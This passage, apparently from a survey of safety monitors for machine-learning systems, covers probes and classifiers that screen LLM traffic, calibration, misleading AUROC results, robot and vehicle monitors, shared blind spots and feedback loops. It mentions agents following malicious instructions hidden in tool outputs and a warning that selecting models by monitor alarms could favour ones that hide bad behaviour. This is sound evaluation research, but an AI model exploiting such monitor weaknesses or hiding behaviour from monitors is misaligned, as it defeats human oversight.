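Small training sets make such shortcuts hard to detect. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a probe trained on 48 prompts with 4,096 activations each. With so few prompts, a linear classifier can use the activations to separate almost any two topics, so high accuracy is weak evidence of what it has learned. The study therefore includes comparison probes trained on unrelated pairs of topics, such as food and technology. If these are equally accurate, the original result is not evidence that the model represents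 anything specific to the policy.

Testing a probe on topics absent from its training data is also useful. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), probes applied to a new domain had an AUROC of 0.943, compared with 0.952 for probes fitted to each domain. This suggests topic mattered little, but all the examples followed one template, so the probes could have relied on wording the domains shared.

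### Are the scores calibrated?

McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes mostly understated the probability that a conversation was high-stakes. Text classifiers have calibration problems too. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the expected calibration error of several published classifiers, averaged over seven benchmarks. It was 0.095 for Llama Guard 3, 0.119 for the 9-billion-parameter version of ShieldGemma and 0.258 for Granite Guardian 3.0. The paper's own new classifier, LLaDA-Guard, had the lowest error at 0.088, which means its scores were still off by about 9 percentage points on average. A larger model is not necessarily better calibrated, since the 27-billion-parameter ShieldGemma had an error of 0.161. Violations are probably much rarer in ordinary use than in these benchmarks, in which case the scores would also need a base-rate correction.

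Developers who only need an alarm can set a threshold from calibration data without treating the score as a probability. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested whether such thresholds kept false alarms within a chosen limit. On a benchmark of high-stakes requests, a monitor that combined text and activations had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64% of the high-stakes cases with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%.

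Part of the reason was a shortage of calibration data. To be 95% confident of keeping the false alarm rate within a 5% limit, developers need at least 59 independent harmless cases, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Gao had 69, so the threshold had to equal the highest score among them. The actual false alarm rate was only 0.7%, and a larger calibration set might have allowed a lower threshold that caught more harmful cases. Another benchmark had only 23 harmless cases, too few to set any threshold.

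In a third test, monitors predicted whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10% produced false alarm rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. Gao attributes the excess to a difference between the calibration tasks and the test tasks, which more data would not have fixed.

False alarms also accumulate over an agent's steps, as they do over the passages of a long text. If a monitor checks a harmless task ten times, and each check independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

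### Systems in use

Developers now combine probes with text classifiers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a system for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which a probe checks every exchange. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a text classifier also checks the exchange, and the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either one alone, apparently because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes.

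In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier for a second check, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The probe can therefore raise many false alarms without users noticing.

When a probe screens every exchange and passes some on to a classifier, the added compute is roughly the probe's compute plus the classifier's compute times the share of exchanges passed on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues use illustrative figures in which a probe adds 0.1% to the compute needed to run the primary model and a large classifier adds 25%. If the probe passes on 5.5% of exchanges, the total is about 0.1% + 0.055 × 25% ≈ 1.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% for the actual system.

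Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit for Gemini. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. Their work informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

OpenAI says it scans certain conversations with GPT-5.6 and blocks unsafe answers while the model writes them. According to the security company NeuralTrust, the system also includes classifiers that run on the model's activations and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

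### When the policy is vague

Suppose a policy forbids "dangerous medical advice" and a user asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. One labeller might consider the answer ordinary health information and another might consider it dangerous. If the second labeller labels the training data, the monitor will learn to raise alarms on such answers, and if they also label the test data, the test will count those alarms as correct.

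McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that this problem affects their work, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. As a check, team members labelled 20 examples from each test collection. Two people agreed with each other on 78% of the examples, and a person agreed with GPT-4o on 87%. This suggests that GPT-4o's labels were reasonable, although the samples were small. But a monitor that reproduced those labels perfectly would have an AUROC of 1 in these tests and still disagree with a person on about 13% of the examples.

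Agreement was lowest on a collection where many prompts required cultural background knowledge. Two people agreed on only 58% of its prompts, and they would have agreed on 50% by guessing if each called half of them high-stakes. The AUROC tests also left out many unclear cases, because the team discarded conversations that GPT-4o rated between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale. The results therefore provide the least evidence about the cases where a vague policy causes the most trouble.

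One remedy is a clearer policy. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that deliberately blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company later rewrote the rules to specify harmless uses in detail, asked experts for feedback, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology requests sent to the less capable model fell by about 85%.

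Much of this reduction probably came from changing what counted as a violation, since the original rules were deliberately broad. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally flags harmful requests, but does not say how often it misses violations. As a safety margin, the company also has the classifier block some requests that are very likely harmless. Whether such a block counts as a false alarm depends on whether one judges it by the actual danger or by the rule.

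Using several labellers can help where the rules are unclear. If seven out of ten people consider a text a violation, developers can label it 0.7 instead of 1. The monitor's output is then more accurately described as an estimate of the share of labellers who would object. Ten copies of one language model are a poor substitute for ten people because they would probably interpret the policy the same way, and someone would still have to check the model.

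Developers should also report how often labellers disagree, preferably for each part of the policy, and give separate test results for disputed cases. Otherwise readers can't easily tell whether a low score is due to a poor monitor or an unclear rule. Where two labellers agree only 58% of the time, rewriting the policy would probably help more than improving the probe.

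## How accurate monitors are in tests

A monitor's measured accuracy depends heavily on what the test measures. A monitor can be good at ranking dangerous cases above safe ones and still stop the system too often, or raise alarms too late for anyone to act. Some researchers therefore measure how much a monitor improves the safety of the whole system and how much useful work it prevents.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

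Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. In the simplest case, all wrong outputs are equally dangerous and all correct outputs are equally useful. For n test inputs:

Safety gain = wrong outputs that trigger an alarm / n

Residual hazard = wrong outputs that trigger no alarm / n

Availability cost = correct outputs that trigger an alarm / n

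Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the primary model's error rate. Dividing the safety gain by that error rate gives the monitor's recall, and dividing the availability cost by the share of correct outputs gives its false alarm rate. Suppose the primary model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs:

| Alarm rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
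|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, low threshold | 80 | 180 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.180 |
| Monitor, high threshold | 50 | 18 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| Alarm on every input | 100 | 900 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.900 |

The last rule has the best possible safety gain, but it makes the system useless.

The general version allows for errors that differ in their consequences. Developers choose a score S for how safe the events after an output are, and a score M for how well the system carries out its task:

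Safety gain = average of S(with monitor) − S(without monitor)

Residual hazard = average of S(perfect model) − S(with monitor)

Availability cost = average of M(without monitor) − M(with monitor)

The choice of S and M can determine whether a monitor appears to work well. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. In each of 53 runs, most with some fault added to the camera images, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The monitor checked the images' contrast and whether detections appeared too suddenly, and the car braked at every alarm. When S and M were defined for each image, the monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065. When they were defined by what happened to the car, the availability cost was 0.80, and the monitor prevented only half of the accidents that would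 otherwise have occurred in 15% of the runs. The availability cost was higher because braking ended the run, so one early false alarm lost all the remaining driving time, whereas a car that could set off again would lose less.

False alarms can reduce safety. In one test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing site. When the monitor rejected a good site, the remaining sites were sometimes worse, so the safety gain was negative for some images.

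### Why a high AUROC can mislead

The AUROC measures how well a monitor ranks violations above non-violations, without using a threshold. The first two rows of the table could describe the same monitor, and so have the same AUROC, even though their availability costs differ by a factor of ten. The AUROC also doesn't change with the base rate. If the primary model were wrong on only 10 of the 1,000 inputs, the AUROC would stay the same, but the low threshold would give a safety gain of 0.008 at an availability cost of 0.198.

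Most of the comparisons behind an AUROC may also be irrelevant to the monitor's purpose. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an AI agent that attempts two programming tasks ten times each. It succeeds nine times on the easy task and once on the hard one. Suppose a monitor ignores what the agent does and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. Of the 100 possible pairs of a failed and a successful attempt, 81 have the failure on the hard task and the success on the easy one, so the score ranks them correctly. Another 18 are ties, which count as half, and one is ranked wrongly. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, but within either task it is 0.50. The score could help someone decide which task to attempt but not whether to stop an attempt.

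In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, over 99.93% of the pairs of attempts involved different tasks or different agents. Scores based only on difficulty had an AUROC of up to 0.945. Among attempts by the same agent at the same task, monitors that used the early part of an attempt had an AUROC of only 0.50 to 0.55. With a fixed computing budget, stopping attempts early began to help at an AUROC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The monitors improved later in an attempt, when there was less computing left to save.

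Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar pattern when seven models each attempted 500 software problems once. A score based on how often 16 other models failed each problem had an AUROC of 0.92, while monitors that read the agent's work reached about 0.62. Shi and Assunção trained fairly simple monitors and used one benchmark, so better monitors might find more evidence in the agent's work.

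### The runway experiment

Dario and colleagues used all three measures to evaluate monitors for their runway detector. They trained the detector on images of 22 runways and tuned it on images of five others, using only the 64% of training images that lay within the stated approach limits. The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and the detector was wrong on about 20% of these images.

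The operational design domain (ODD) monitor checked the aircraft's position and orientation, the out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checked four image properties, and the model-scope monitor compared the detector's internal features with boxes fitted to its correct detections.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
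| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Model scope | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| ODD and model scope | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| OOD and model scope | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

All three monitors together caught 48% of the errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images. The same number of random alarms would have caught 41% of the errors.

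Only the model-scope monitor was clearly better than chance at finding errors when used alone. It raised alarms on 11% of images and caught 20% of the errors. The ODD monitor raised alarms on 21% of images and caught 23% of the errors, and the OOD monitor raised alarms on 19% and caught 20%, but neither is designed to detect wrong boxes.

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other because their separate safety gains are nearly additive. The monitors caught largely different errors, but independent random alarms would too. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two caught about 23 more errors per thousand images and rejected 108 more correct detections. Random alarms on the remaining images would have done about as well.

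The team then altered the test images by adding brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise, each at three levels. They tested only the OOD and model-scope monitors on these images, because the changes did not affect the position data, so the ODD monitor could not have detected them.

Under medium and heavy noise, the OOD monitor left no residual hazard. Its safety gain was 0.600 at the medium level and 0.816 at the heavy level, with availability costs of 0.400 and 0.184. At each level the two figures add up to 1, which means that the monitor rejected every image. Any monitor that does this leaves no residual hazard, so the result doesn't show that the OOD monitor can tell wrong detections from correct ones. Rejecting everything may still be the right response to a broken camera.

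The OOD monitor did much worse on a blur that imitates frosted glass. At the medium blur level, the detector was wrong on 39% of images. The monitor flagged 16% of the wrong detections and 22% of the correct ones, so its alarms were worse than random. Combined with the model-scope monitor, it still caught only 29% of the errors.

Dario and colleagues consider a high rejection rate acceptable for damage that rarely occurs, but they conclude that the monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

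### The 2021 benchmark

An earlier study, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021), had even more discouraging results. It tested three monitors on 79 datasets built from photographs of traffic signs and everyday objects. The datasets included unknown classes, bad weather, sensor faults and adversarial attacks. The first monitor tried to reconstruct each image and raised an alarm if the reconstruction was poor. The second drew boxes around the classifier's internal features, and the third used an adjusted version of the classifier's confidence.

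The team measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect monitor, 0 for random alarms and −1 for a monitor that is always wrong. In the tests with unknown classes, the monitors scored from 0.01 to 0.23. The team concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random ones overall, although results varied widely. On traffic signs, the reconstruction monitor scored 0.81 in heavy snow and −0.28 in thick fog.

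The monitors also made results worse on ordinary images of traffic signs. The classifier alone had a coefficient of 0.96. This fell to between 0.50 and 0.64 when a monitor cancelled its suspicious answers, because the monitors cancelled so many correct answers.

These results came from a small, old type of network. The team set the alarm thresholds using only normal images, which they argued was realistic because developers can't know which problems will occur. This also made the monitors' task harder.

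The next year, Guérin and colleagues, including two of the benchmark's authors, argued that tests should score monitors on how well they catch the primary model's errors instead of how well they detect unfamiliar inputs. In their tests, the box monitor caught about three quarters of the errors, but this result isn't directly comparable with those from 2021 because the tests used larger networks and different images. In a later survey, Ferreira and colleagues likewise attribute the missed errors and false alarms in the 2021 results to a mismatch between what the monitors detect and what the system needs.

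### Acting on an alarm

Even a correct alarm has little value if it arrives too late. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated robot arms. The primary models were two robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

The team ran each task normally and saved the complete state of the simulation and the policy every eight or ten steps. They then restored these states and tried different responses. In some restarts the policy continued, and in others the arm first paused, released any object it was holding and backed away. The team made 128,340 restarts from 1,562 original runs, of which 262 had failed. They called a state recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success from it was at least 50%.

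One policy failed 66 times on altered versions of its tasks. Only 14 of these failures included a state from which the policy could have recovered by continuing, compared with 34 when the recovery manoeuvre was also available. In tests with a deliberately weakened policy, however, the manoeuvre reduced the number of recoverable failures. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the available response as well as the monitor.

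In tests where the only option was to continue, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the last recoverable state, counting only failures that had both an alarm and a recoverable state. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues caution against reading this as proof of poor timing. The last recoverable state often came early in a run, so even a random alarm would have been too late in about 73% of recoverable failures in most of these tests. This state also moved when the team changed the time limit.

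Differences in run length distorted the AUROC. Every failed run lasted until the time limit of 220 steps, while successful runs ended earlier, so a score that only counted steps had a perfect AUROC of 1.000. One monitor measured the time since the arm last moved more than a centimetre between checks. Its AUROC was 0.979 over whole runs but only 0.637 when the comparison covered only an early part of each task.

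Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated when it is worth stopping the robot and restarting the task. Acting on alarms saves money only if the false alarm rate is below

f\* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T − t) / K

Here p is the share of runs that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, and c is the cost of one step. T is the length of a failed run and t is the average time of the alarm, so an alarm saves T − t steps on average. K is the extra cost of a needless restart, including the new attempt.

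For the monitor that tracked the arm's movement, p was 0.137, d was 0.879 and T − t was 87 steps. With the cost of a reset as the unit, c was about 0.00103 and K was about 1.24. The highest affordable false alarm rate was therefore

0.159 × 0.879 × 0.00103 × 87 / 1.24 ≈ 0.010

The actual false alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on the alarms was worse than ignoring them. Even with a detector that recognised every failure at the start, acting on alarms would be worthwhile only if false alarms occurred on no more than about 3% of successful runs.

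The calculation assumes that a typical successful run costs a tenth as much as a reset. The monitor still increased the total cost when the team raised this to half. But all the failures were timeouts in simulation. Far more false alarms would be justified if the robot could break something or hurt someone, or if it failed more often. Another monitor slightly reduced the total cost in some tests with the weakened policy.

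Other work gives more encouraging results on timing. *Dual Stress* (2026) describes a monitor that warns of collisions in a navigation system. The researchers re-ran 85 simulated scenarios with full braking from the moment of the alarm, which prevented the crash. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that alarms for robot policies came before the average time at which failures began. However, such alarms may not leave enough time in every run, and a failure may begin after the last chance to recover.

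### What a convincing test needs

Developers need to split the data so that related cases stay on the same side. Dario and colleagues did this with all images of a runway, which avoids the leakage that may have affected the York sign monitor. In the robot study, the simpler monitors' training and test sets contained different variants of the same basic tasks. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues acknowledge that the false alarm rates therefore may not apply to new tasks. A monitor used to decide whether to stop an attempt also needs to be tested on repeated attempts at the same task, because it may have learned only which tasks are hard.

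The test also needs a realistic share of violations and enough cases to measure rare errors. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) describes a monitor that raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving simulations. Its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 36 false alarms in 1,000 such trips. The monitor also caught 29 of 31 failures, but by the same calculation it could miss as many as 21% of failures.

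A test should include some kinds of violation that the developers did not use to build the monitor or set its threshold. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) compared different data for tuning thresholds, using 24 combinations of dataset, network and monitor and nine kinds of problem, such as blur, new classes and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when the tuning data included the same kind of problem as the test. When it did not, adding the eight other kinds gave no overall advantage over using ordinary images alone. Many published tests may therefore overstate how well a monitor handles kinds of problem its developers did not anticipate.

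Choosing the threshold that maximises the F1 score can make a monitor useless. In 116 of 864 experiments, Dang and colleagues found that this method led the monitor to reject every test image. This can happen when the tuning data contains mostly errors. If 80% of the cases are errors, rejecting everything gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.8, for an F1 score of 0.89. The team avoided the problem by balancing the tuning data or by maximising the geometric mean of recall and the share of correct outputs accepted, which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

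Finally, the test should include the response to an alarm and the downsides of that response. Retrying a failed programming task helps if the agent made an unlucky mistake but probably not if the task is too hard for it. Shi and Assunção found that their monitors could not tell these cases apart. According to *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), even perfect prediction would raise success rates by at most 4 to 8 percentage points in the agents tested, because interrupting an agent can also spoil its work.

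In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), Platt scaling reduced a monitor's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 without improving the decisions based on its scores. Among cases with a failure score above 0.7, the best response was to intervene in 46% and to give up in 48%. The two kinds of case were mixed together along the scale, so no score threshold could separate them.

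## How a monitor fails when conditions change

A learned monitor has its own specification. Developers measure its error rates and calibrate its scores on particular data, and the results apply only while the inputs resemble that data, the primary model makes the same kinds of error, and the labels keep their meaning. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) notes that a safety monitor must itself perform well under distribution shift.

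This is hard to achieve because unfamiliar conditions often produce the most violations. Suppose a car spends 5% of its time in conditions missing from the training data of both the primary model and the monitor. The primary model is wrong on 40% of inputs in those conditions and on 1% elsewhere, so about 68% of its errors occur in unfamiliar conditions. If the monitor misses 5% of errors in familiar conditions and 60% in unfamiliar ones, it misses about 42% of all errors, whereas a test on familiar data would have estimated 5%.

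### Changes in the environment

A monitor learns which patterns accompanied violations in its training data, but these patterns may not predict violations well in a new environment. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) gives an example from robotics. A robot sometimes recovers by itself after an alarm, so the researchers trained a classifier to filter out such alarms. On the best of four tasks, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.83 when its training data came from the same task. When it was trained on one task and tested on another, the AUROC was only about 0.5. Similarly, the Gemini probes trained on short texts missed most violations in long ones.

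Learned alarms in hospitals provide evidence over longer periods. They predict what will happen to a patient, not whether another model is wrong, but they depend on the same kinds of assumption. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, a model trained on data from 2016 and 2017 predicted which emergency patients would need a bed over the next six years. Its AUROC was 0.860 on the training data and 0.875 in the later years, so it still ranked patients well. But the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Small errors in the same direction can cause this without changing the ranking, so AUROC alone would not reveal the problem. With 200 patients a day, for example, estimates that are 3.7 percentage points too high add up to an error of 7.4 beds.

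Sometimes the definition of a violation changes. In 2016, international guidelines adopted a new definition of sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) based on organ dysfunction. According to *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, alarms trained on the old definition perform erratically when tested against the new one. A monitor of the input data could not detect this change, because the patients and their measurements may be the same as before.

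Moving a monitor to a new location can affect its performance as much as using it in a later year. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, a sepsis alarm. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that at a large academic centre, the model had an AUROC of 0.63, missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalisations. These figures don't show how much of the poor performance came from the change of hospital.

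### Shared blind spots

A monitor adds little protection if it fails on the same inputs as the primary model. Suppose a pedestrian detector overlooks 10% of pedestrians, and a monitor that searches the same camera images for missed pedestrians also overlooks 10%. If their failures were independent, both would overlook only 1%. But suppose that a tenth of pedestrians appear in strong glare, where each system overlooks 90% of them, and that each overlooks only about 1.1% of the rest. Each system still overlooks 10% overall, but both overlook

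0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011² ≈ 0.081

or about 8.1% of pedestrians. The monitor reduces the share of unnoticed pedestrians from 10% to 8.1%, when the developers expected 1%. This happens even though the two systems fail independently within each kind of lighting. If m is the miss rate that both systems have in a given condition, then

P(both miss) = average of m² = (average of m)² + variance of m

so the risk grows with the difference between easy and hard conditions. Measuring each system's overall miss rate doesn't reveal the variance.

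Monitors that read the primary model's internal features can miss unfamiliar inputs when those features don't separate them from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether its features could be used to detect pictures of dogs as out-of-distribution. A standard measure of distance from the training features had an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped heavily.

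A better distance measure would not necessarily help. Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information that a real monitor wouldn't have. Even this classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder image collections, which suggests that the features lacked much of the information needed to tell them apart.

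Separately built systems can share faults too. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI coding agents write many versions of a missile-defence program from one specification. They then ran a million inputs through the 48 versions that had passed a first test. Two or more versions failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

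A majority vote among three versions still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. If the versions had failed independently, the average would have been below 0.5, since two versions would rarely have failed on the same input. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. The remaining groups averaged about 416, slightly more than the average for a single version. The difference depended on whether two members of a group had the same fault. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had received.

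These were ordinary programs, but language models that judge text show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, and when they were individually more accurate. Replacing two weak monitors with two strong ones could therefore make them less independent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model, and passing cases between the two brought only small gains. The researchers could not determine whether the shared errors came from similar training, unstated conventions in the scoring rules or disagreement among the human raters.

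### When the primary model changes

A monitor's miss rate depends on which errors the primary model makes, so retraining the primary model can change the miss rate even if the monitor and the environment stay the same. Developers therefore can't reliably predict the accident rate of a monitored system by measuring once what share of dangerous situations the monitor fails to resolve, then multiplying that share by each new primary model's accident rate without the monitor.

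Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this reasoning on a simulated car. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning drove the car, and they saved five versions of it at different stages of training. The monitor used a laser scanner and fixed rules to brake before a collision. It used different sensors from the network and had no learned parts, so the experiment isolates the effect of changing the primary model.

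The team tested each version in 2,400 scenarios. They first let the car drive without the monitor, then replayed the same run with the monitor switched on. To make sure that an early false alarm didn't prevent the dangerous situation from arising, they allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the original crash. Coverage is the share of crashes that the monitor prevented. The crash rate of the whole car is therefore

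crashes with monitor = crashes without monitor × (1 − coverage)

The results for the second version of the network and the more extensively trained fifth version were:

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
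| Twice both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

In all four conditions, the fifth version caused fewer crashes by itself but more when combined with the monitor. With twice the vehicles, it caused 26% fewer crashes without the monitor and 18% more with it. The network had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor would have prevented, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were too difficult for the monitor.

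Multiplying the fifth version's crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent with the second version predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over the four conditions. The actual rate was 0.174, so this shortcut underestimates it by 39%. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the learned component and the monitor together again after every change to the component.

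The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the primary model, and with the monitor, the fifth version was still safer than the first. The result therefore doesn't mean that better primary models usually make systems less safe. The simulated car was far worse than any real product, crashing every few kilometres at best without the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present the experiment as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. They also left out crashes caused by the monitor itself, such as when the vehicle brakes unnecessarily and another car hits it from behind. A network that learns bolder but safe manoeuvres could trigger more of these crashes.

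A learned monitor may also need new training labels, as the York sign monitor would if developers retrained its classifier. If developers select new versions of the primary model by how rarely each triggers the monitor, they might accidentally choose one that is better at hiding bad behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of this risk but expects the effect to be minor in practice.

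As a model improves, it also fails less often, so fewer false alarms are worth tolerating. In the robot tests by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, acting on alarms saved the most with a deliberately weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs.

### How alarms change later data

When people act on an alarm, they change the outcome that the monitor predicted. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which this can bias the next version of the monitor. The first is that successful treatment makes a dangerous condition look safer in the records. Suppose 40 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of symptoms would die without extra treatment, and an alarm leads to treatment that saves 20 of them. The recorded death rate is then 20%. If developers retrain the monitor on these records, and the alarm sounds only when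 the predicted risk is above 30%, it will stop sounding for these patients. They will no longer get the extra treatment, and their death rate will return to 40%.

Acting on an alarm can also make its prediction come true. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a hospital that offers an intensive form of life support only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. If a model predicts 9% for a group of patients, none receive the treatment. More of them die, and a retrained model may predict 0%, even if the treatment has since improved enough to save some of them. A robot monitor would develop the same fault if its developers counted every run stopped by an alarm as a failure.

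In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022) simulated such feedback with hospital records. They trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care, changed some later outcomes as if doctors had acted on its predictions, and retrained it. They set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths. When only 5% of correct alarms prevented a death, one round of retraining lowered the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.74 and raised the false alarm rate from 56% to 73%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk.

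Prevented deaths may not explain the whole decline. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model classified as safe, and changed up to 1% of those patients' outcomes to death. Since most patients survive, even 1% could add many misleading labels. Removing patients whose treatment the model had influenced, or recording that influence as an extra input, did not fully restore performance. The published version of the study, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), also simulated two alarms used together, one for kidney injury and one for death. Acting on either reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%, so feedback from one monitor can make another less accurate when they check related assumptions.

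In a simulator, developers can replay a run without the intervention, as Terrosi and colleagues did. Hospitals can't do this, but they can randomly assign some units to use an alarm and others to work without it. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend such trials where they are practical and ethical. They also suggest models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment, though these require strong assumptions when the data come from ordinary practice.

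### Frozen and updated monitors

If conditions keep changing, the obvious response is to keep training the monitor. Adjusting the threshold, as the adaptive conformal methods do, can return the false alarm rate to its target, but it doesn't change the order of the scores. If failing runs no longer score higher than successful ones, the monitor needs retraining.

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, tested this on robot arms. Their monitor is a small neural network that reads a robot policy's internal activations and estimates the risk that the run will fail. After each run, it receives one label, success or failure. The program keeps the network's hidden layers fixed and refits only the last layer by minimising

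Σ (y − θ · z)² + a‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here z is the output of the hidden layers, y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, θ is the new set of weights and θ₀ is the original set. The first term fits the outcomes seen so far, counting older runs slightly less. The second term keeps the new weights close to the original ones while there are few outcomes, and the parameter a determines how strongly.

The simulated changes included dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera, and wear that weakened the robot's grip or movements. Some tests changed the light and the objects together, and others changed only the colour of the walls, which was meant to be harmless. Each condition lasted 60 runs, and the monitor got no signal that anything had changed. The tests also included replays of 434 recorded runs of real robot arms, in which the task or the policy version switched without warning.

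| Test | AUROC, frozen | AUROC, updated |
|---|---|---|
| Ten long tasks | 0.707 | 0.736 |
| Ten kitchen tasks | 0.698 | 0.748 |
| Seven other kinds of change | 0.781 | 0.802 |
| Nine short tasks | 0.719 | 0.752 |
| Nine short tasks, the team's own policy | 0.663 | 0.656 |
| Real arms, after a switch | 0.536 | 0.656 |
| Real arms, before a switch | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The AUROC here compares only runs of the same task and excludes anything after the shortest run ended, so the monitor could not score higher by recognising hard tasks or counting steps. Updating helped modestly in four of the five simulated tests, although the result for the long tasks was borderline. It made no clear difference with the policy the team fine-tuned themselves.

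Updating helped more on the real arms, but not immediately. In the first ten runs after a switch, when people may need a monitor most, the updated and frozen monitors both had an AUROC of 0.53. In runs 21 to 30, the updated monitor reached 0.71 and the frozen one 0.51. Before any switch, updating made the monitor worse, probably because a few new outcomes added more noise than information.

A version that retrained from scratch whenever a statistical test detected a change did worse than the frozen monitor in every simulated test. On the real arms, a full reset at the exact moment of the switch reached 0.613, better than the frozen monitor but worse than gradual updating. Most of the real switches changed the task and the policy's weights together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a new environment from that of a new primary model. For one of the four policies, the frozen monitor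 ranked runs equally well before and after the switch, so the update improved a monitor that was already weak rather than reversing a decline caused by the switch.

### What updating can teach a monitor

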